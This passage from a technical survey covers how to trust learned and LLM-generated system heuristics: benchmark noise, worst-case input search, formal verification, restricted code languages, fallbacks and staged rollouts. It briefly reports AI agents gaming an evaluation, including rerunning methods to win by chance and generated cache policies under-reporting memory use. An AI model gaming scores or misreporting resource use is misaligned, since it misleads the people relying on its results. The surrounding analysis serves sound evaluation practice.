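A higher score did not always mean a better audit result, either. In the Petri audit for deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, respectively. Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, though Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two faults. Luck may explain part of this pattern. With about 150 methods and 200 examples per benchmark, the union-bound margin for one benchmark is about 0.15, so much of the order near the top may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent reran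 the same method in the hope that chance would give it a better score.

The capability benchmarks were too small to detect moderate damage. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten searches, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error for 200 prompts, so the methods passed. If training had no effect and the searches were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The searches used the same prompts and some of the same models, so the evidence is weaker than that, but the training probably made the models worse at following instructions.

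### Matching the remedy to the cause

These cases involve four causes of a misleading score, each with its own remedy:

| Cause | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Experts review both failed and passed solutions | Repair or remove the tasks and rescore every model |
| Exposure in training | The model can reproduce answers it was not shown, or does worse on comparable new tasks | Use private tasks, or tasks written after the model's training |
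| Exploitation of the scorer | Records of the attempts show forbidden shortcuts | Close the shortcut and run the test again |
| Real but narrow skill | The gain disappears on a different benchmark or in use | Optimise several different benchmarks and keep another for testing |

A remedy for one cause may not address another. Moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro reduced exposure but left many faulty tests. Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up a fix but not from recalling one from its training data. A held-out benchmark can reveal narrow skill, but if it uses the same faulty evaluator as the original, a model can exploit it in the same way. For example, the cache policies that under-reported their memory could have done so on any workload.

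When training is underspecified, developers need to test several copies trained the same way, because one may have the broader skill even if another lacks it. If none has it, they need to change the training data or the set of benchmarks they optimise for.

Narrow skill doesn't need a remedy if a company's work closely resembles the benchmark, because the company can use a model that is good only at that kind of work. The other three causes make the score unreliable even for exactly the kind of work the benchmark contains.

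## Worst-case search, verification and run-time fallbacks

A component can score well on average on a benchmark with sound tests and varied cases, yet do very badly on a rare input. Random testing finds such inputs slowly. If one makes up a millionth of the workload, 10,000 random cases have only a 1% chance of including it. Engineers can instead search for bad inputs directly, prove that a component never makes a certain kind of bad decision, or limit the damage while the system is running.

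### Searching for the worst input

Microsoft uses a heuristic called demand pinning to route traffic between pairs of sites on its wide-area network. It sends each small demand along the shortest path, then runs an optimiser on the larger ones. This is faster than optimising all the routes together, but the small demands can take up capacity that the larger ones need.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five sites. The links from site 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from 1 to 3 through sites 4 and 5 can carry 50. Users want to send 50 units from 1 to 3, 100 from 1 to 2, and 100 from 2 to 3. Pinning sends the 50 units through site 2, which leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units. If the 50 units took the longer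 route, the network would carry all 250.

Their tool, MetaOpt, finds such demands automatically by solving

max over I of H′(I) − H(I)

where I is the input, H(I) is the heuristic's result and H′(I) is the result of a reference method, usually the best possible one. The engineer can restrict I to realistic inputs.

An ordinary solver can't handle this problem directly, because the heuristic itself contains an optimisation. If the solver could set the heuristic's routes freely, it would maximise the gap by having the heuristic send no traffic. MetaOpt therefore adds conditions that only the heuristic's real output can meet. One method relies on the companion minimisation problem that every linear maximisation problem has. The two problems have equal values only at their best solutions, so requiring equal values restricts the solver to routes the heuristic would choose. The reference doesn't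 need this condition, because maximising the gap already maximises its result.

To handle large networks, MetaOpt lets each demand take only a few values and solves the network in parts. It can therefore miss the worst input, so the gap it finds is a lower bound on the true worst-case gap.

On a public network map with 197 sites, MetaOpt found demands for which pinning fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of the total link capacity. On a production network with eight sites, the largest gap it found was 2.3%. Namyar and colleagues then restricted the search to demands that were strongly local, as real traffic is. This cut the share of site pairs with any traffic from 54% to 12%, but the gap on the large network fell only to 33.4%.

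The bad inputs also showed what was wrong with the heuristic. They contained many demands between distant sites that were just below the pinning threshold, and each took up capacity on a long chain of links. Pinning only the small demands between nearby sites made the gap 12.5 times smaller in one setting. Random search and two other methods that don't use information about how the heuristic works got stuck at much smaller gaps. MetaOpt found gaps 1.7 to 17 times as large as those found by the next best method.

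The reference can also be another heuristic, so an engineer can find out how much worse a replacement could be than the existing rule. Namyar and colleagues compared two packet schedulers by counting how often a packet waited behind less urgent ones. Each scheduler did worse than the other on some inputs. On one sequence of 18 packets, the counts were 6 for the first scheduler and 37 for the second. On another, they were 24 and 11.

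MetaOpt finds how badly a heuristic can perform on an input, but not how often such inputs occur. How much the frequency matters depends on the system. A network owner may have to buy enough capacity for the worst hour of the year, while a cache's performance depends on all the requests it serves, so one bad hour matters little. MetaOpt also needs the heuristic written as mathematical constraints, so it cannot directly analyze a C++ program produced by a selection loop.

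### Using bad inputs to improve a heuristic

FunSearch and similar loops usually score candidates on random inputs. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, built a system called Robusta that uses bad inputs instead. It starts with demand pinning and works as follows:

1. MetaOpt and a related tool find several regions of the input space where pinning does badly.
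2. An analyser lists the routes on which pinning and the optimum differ.
3. A language model turns the bad inputs and the list into suggestions for improvement.
4. A loop like FunSearch uses the suggestions to write a separate heuristic for each region, favouring candidates that reduce the worst gap on that region's training inputs.

In one region, a few large demands shared congested links with many small ones. The new heuristic for that region routed the large demands first, the reverse of what pinning does.

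Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta with FunSearch on a network of 20 sites, using 1,500 inputs that neither search had used. Robusta's largest shortfall from the optimum was 0.5% of pinning's, and FunSearch's was 14%. FunSearch had tuned its heuristics on random samples. The average shortfalls were 0.01% for Robusta and 2.07% for FunSearch. Robusta's heuristics took as long to run as pinning, and FunSearch's were 4% faster.

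The test probably favours Robusta. The held-out inputs appear to come from the same search for pinning's weaknesses as Robusta's training inputs, so only FunSearch faced a distribution shift. The averages may therefore be a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic.

The 0.5% is also not a worst case for the new heuristics. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic it analyses, and the language models could not write one for their own code. Throughout the search, Karimi and colleagues therefore used inputs that were bad for pinning. A new heuristic may have weaknesses that these inputs do not expose.

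The gain partly carried over to a larger network with almost 200 sites. Pinning's worst shortfall there was 46%, and heuristics evolved on a smaller network reduced it to 27% without further changes. The improvement was much smaller than on the 20-site network, where the shortfall almost disappeared.

In a separate single-round test, the model wrote better heuristics from short suggestions than from the raw inputs and route differences. Karimi and colleagues attribute this to the shorter prompt. A long prompt may also have worsened the model's output in Cheng and colleagues' spot-instance searches.

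### Proving a property of a learned controller

Aurora is a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It takes 30 numbers as input, so even if each could have only ten values, there would be 10³⁰ combinations to test. Formal verification replaces these tests with a mathematical proof that, for every input in a region X, the output is in a region Y. For the rule "do not speed up when delay stays high", X contains every recent history in which delay stayed high, and Y contains every output that keeps or lowers the sending rate.

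Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) introduced the verification tool whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. They used it to prove that learned controllers for congestion, video streaming and job scheduling met some natural requirements, and to find situations in which the controllers violated others. The first version could rarely prove anything about a controller that runs indefinitely. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) added a method for such proofs in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

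Aurora's inputs are three measurements from each of the last ten steps: how fast the delay is changing, how it compares with the lowest delay so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which data arrives. The network has one hidden layer of 48 neurons and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually slows down if network conditions stay poor. Their tool searched for a counterexample, a run of five steps with poor conditions throughout and no reduction in the sending rate. Each step's input had to share nine of its ten sets of measurements with the input before it. The tool showed that no such run exists from any starting point. A longer run can't exist either, because it would contain a run of five.

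The proof took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. Proving the matching property, that Aurora eventually speeds up if conditions stay excellent, required runs of only two steps and took a few seconds. Longer runs take more computation because the solver must handle a copy of the network for each step. Each hidden neuron either outputs zero or passes its value on, so 48 neurons have up to 2⁴⁸ patterns of activity, and five copies have up to 2²⁴⁰. A solver can rule out many patterns at once, but the work can still grow exponentially. Aurora has only about 1,500 adjustable parameters, so this result does not show that the method would work for a network with millions.

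These properties are also weak because any reduction counts, however small. A controller that lowered its rate by a thousandth of a percent every fifth step would pass. Aurora violated a stricter requirement, that it never slow down in the next step when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues could then use the tool to calculate an upper limit on the unwanted reduction.

They also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and looked for poor network conditions in which each copy failed to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest recent ratio of sending rate to arrival rate was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on the size of the ratios themselves. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image recognition, and here researchers could use a verifier to describe how the copies differed without a new set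 of test cases. Because the copies differ, a proof for one does not apply to another, so developers have to repeat verification whenever they retrain.

### Training a controller towards a proof

If verification fails, developers know that the network needs to change but not how. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe a system, later renamed Canopy, that uses the verifier during training. They applied it to Orca, a controller in which a neural network adjusts the output of TCP Cubic, a standard hand-written rule. Cubic calculates a window, the amount of data that can be in transit at once, and Orca periodically changes it to

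window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

where a is the network's output, between −1 and 1. The network can therefore shrink Cubic's window to a quarter or make it up to four times as large.

This limit on a single adjustment did not prevent long periods of poor performance. In one test, Cubic suggested a window of over 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it to under 50 and left much of the connection unused. In another, random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay made Orca send far too slowly.

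The verifier in Yang and colleagues' system passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron calculates 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Its lowest value is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 and its highest is 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, so the next layer receives the range from 0 to 1. Repeating this for each layer gives a range that contains every possible output. If that whole range satisfies the property, the property holds for every input in the region.

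The calculated range can be too wide. For example, if two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the calculation treats them as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. A failed check therefore does not prove that the controller can misbehave. This imprecision is a tradeoff for a method fast enough to use repeatedly during training.

Training also uses the distance between the calculated range and the permitted one. If a property allows outputs up to 0 and the calculated range ends at 0.3, reducing that end to 0.1 counts as progress, even though the proof still fails. Training also keeps Orca's usual reward for high throughput and low delay, because a controller that never increased its window would satisfy the delay property but be useless.

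With a performance property, the new controller's 95th-percentile queueing delay was up to 78% lower than Orca's, and it used a similar amount of the available bandwidth. The proofs cover large parts of the input space but not all. An operator could let the neural network adjust the window only in the parts with a proof, and use Cubic alone elsewhere.

### Restricting what generated code can do

Developers can also get some guarantees by limiting what a component can do, without analysing each new one. After finding cache policies that under-reported their memory use, Dwivedula and colleagues designed Vulcan so that a language model writes only the code that makes the decision. This code can either score each candidate, such as an object in a cache, or return one number, such as a window size. Developers write the code that collects the measurements and carries out the decision, and a trusted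 library calculates averages and other statistics.

The model writes this code in Anvil, a small language without pointers, arrays, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid Anvil program therefore avoids invalid memory accesses and memory leaks, and always finishes, provided the library functions it calls are also safe. No one has to prove these properties again for each new heuristic.

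None of these properties concerns performance. A valid program could give the most useful object in the cache the lowest score and evict it first. It could also finish too slowly to be useful. In a simulator, Vulcan's cache policies took on average 13.4 times as long to run as a simple first-in, first-out rule.

An interface that is too narrow leaves little room for improvement. In one experiment, a standard rule picked eight objects and the generated code could only choose which of them to evict. When the standard rule was to evict the least recently used object, the best evolved policy reduced misses by 0.05–7.76% relative to first-in, first-out, while the standard rule alone reduced them by 0.04–7.53%.

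Vulcan's wider interface did not clearly reduce performance. When scheduling jobs on spot instances in one region, its policy saved 1.7 times as much money as one from an unrestricted search with the same number of rounds. With several regions to choose from, it saved about 7% less than the policy from the unrestricted search.

A policy for moving data between fast and slow memory also kept its gain outside the search environment. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved it on an emulator with a single benchmark program. On real hardware, it was 14.2% faster than a strong hand-designed system on that program and about equal on three programs it had not seen, though three programs are a small test.

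### Choosing among an existing optimiser's plans

An advisory component chooses among options that an established system has produced. Bao, one of the learned query optimisers in the re-tests, has PostgreSQL make several plans under different restrictions and picks the one with the lowest predicted running time. Every plan gives the correct answer, but Bao can still pick a slow one, as it did for some queries after training on only half of the film database.

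*PARQO* (Xiu, Agarwal and Yang, 2024) takes errors in PostgreSQL's row estimates into account when choosing a query plan. It records how far the estimates were from the true row counts in past queries. For a new query, it draws many possible true counts from this record, has PostgreSQL plan for each, and picks the resulting plan with the lowest expected penalty. In the paper's main definition, a plan has no penalty if its cost is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible cost. Otherwise, the penalty is the full difference between the two costs.

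Suppose the tolerance is 20%, and past errors suggest a 90% chance that a row estimate is about right and a 10% chance that it is far too low:

| | Cost if the estimate is right | Cost if it is too low | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 × 850 = 85 |
| Plan B | 130 | 150 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

An ordinary optimiser trusts the estimate and picks A, while this method picks B.

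Xiu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one query from the Join Order Benchmark. They divided the film database into nine periods and chose a plan using only the fifth. That plan was faster on all nine than the plans PostgreSQL made separately for each, by a factor of 3.86 on average. But the method depends on the record of past errors, so the expected penalties will be wrong if new queries cause a kind of error that the record does not contain.

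### Returning control to the old heuristic

A fallback watches the component at run time and hands control to the old heuristic when something goes wrong. The benefit can be large even if failures are rare. Suppose every request takes 1 unit of time with the old heuristic. A new component cuts this by 5% on 95% of requests but triples it on the other 5%. The average becomes

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.0525

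so latency rises by 5.25%, although 19 out of 20 requests are faster. If a fallback limits the loss on the bad requests to 20%, the average is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.9625

which is a gain of 3.75%. Without the fallback, the component is worthwhile only if fewer than about 2.4% of requests go badly. With it, the limit is 20%.

Failures are hard to detect in time. A simple timeout has to wait at least 0.95 units, or it would interrupt the good requests. If the old heuristic then starts from the beginning, a bad request takes 1.95 units and the average is exactly 1, so the timeout prevents a loss but also removes the whole gain. To limit the loss on a bad request to 20%, the monitor has to detect it after only 0.2 units, for example by checking whether a query has already produced many more rows than predicted.

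False alarms reduce the 3.75% gain. If the monitor wrongly interrupts a good request after 0.2 units, that request takes 1.2 units instead of 0.95. The gain disappears once this happens to about 16% of the good requests.

Running both methods at once and taking the first result would need no detection. Bad requests would take 1 unit, and the average gain would be 4.75%. But this can nearly double the work, and on a busy server the extra load could slow every request by more than 4.75%.

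Many decisions can't be restarted. When a cache evicts the wrong object, a fallback can't undo the resulting miss and can only prevent further ones. The cache receives every request, so it can still compare the learned policy with the fallback accurately, as the switching algorithms that Chłędowski and colleagues tested do. A video service can't make this comparison accurately because it never measures how long a different version of a chunk would have taken to arrive.

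A monitor can also check the inputs instead of the results, and switch to the fallback before any harm occurs. For an evolved bin-packing rule, it could compare the sizes of arriving items with those in the training data. Such a monitor detects only changes in what it measures, and inputs with identical measurements can still need different decisions. Colbert and colleagues suspect this is true of AMD's shaders.

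The old heuristic must also do well where the new component fails. Namyar and colleagues tested this with demand pinning and another routing heuristic, which seemed to have different weaknesses. Running both and always taking the better result reduced the largest gap by only 6%, because MetaOpt found demands that triggered the weaknesses of both at once.

### Releasing a component in stages

A staged rollout first gives the new component a small share of traffic, and increases the share only if the results are good. At 1% of requests, the example component without a fallback would raise the service's average latency by only about 0.05%. Engineers who compare that 1% with a random group of requests still using the old heuristic would see the full 5.25% difference.

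The size of the first stage determines what differences it can detect. If the standard deviation of latency is about as large as its average, and the comparison group is much larger than the first stage, around 1,500 requests are enough for a 5.25% difference in average latency to be twice its standard error. A 1% difference needs about 40,000 requests. Detecting differences in rare outcomes, such as stalls in the Puffer trial, takes far more data.

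Requests from the same customer often resemble each other, so the number of customers matters as well. If the component fails badly for one customer in 1,000, a first stage with 1,000 randomly chosen customers has a 63% chance of including at least one such customer, and a stage with 3,000 has a 95% chance. Engineers also have to look at results for individual customers, because one bad result among 3,000 barely changes the average. A three-day stage in the middle of a month will not include the reports that an accounting department runs at the end of the month.

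Some problems appear only when most of the system uses the new component. A congestion controller that takes more than its fair share of a connection's bandwidth looks good while it competes with older controllers, but may cause severe delays when every sender uses it. Later stages of a rollout therefore need as much monitoring as the first, and engineers should keep the old heuristic installed until the new component has handled the full load for some time.
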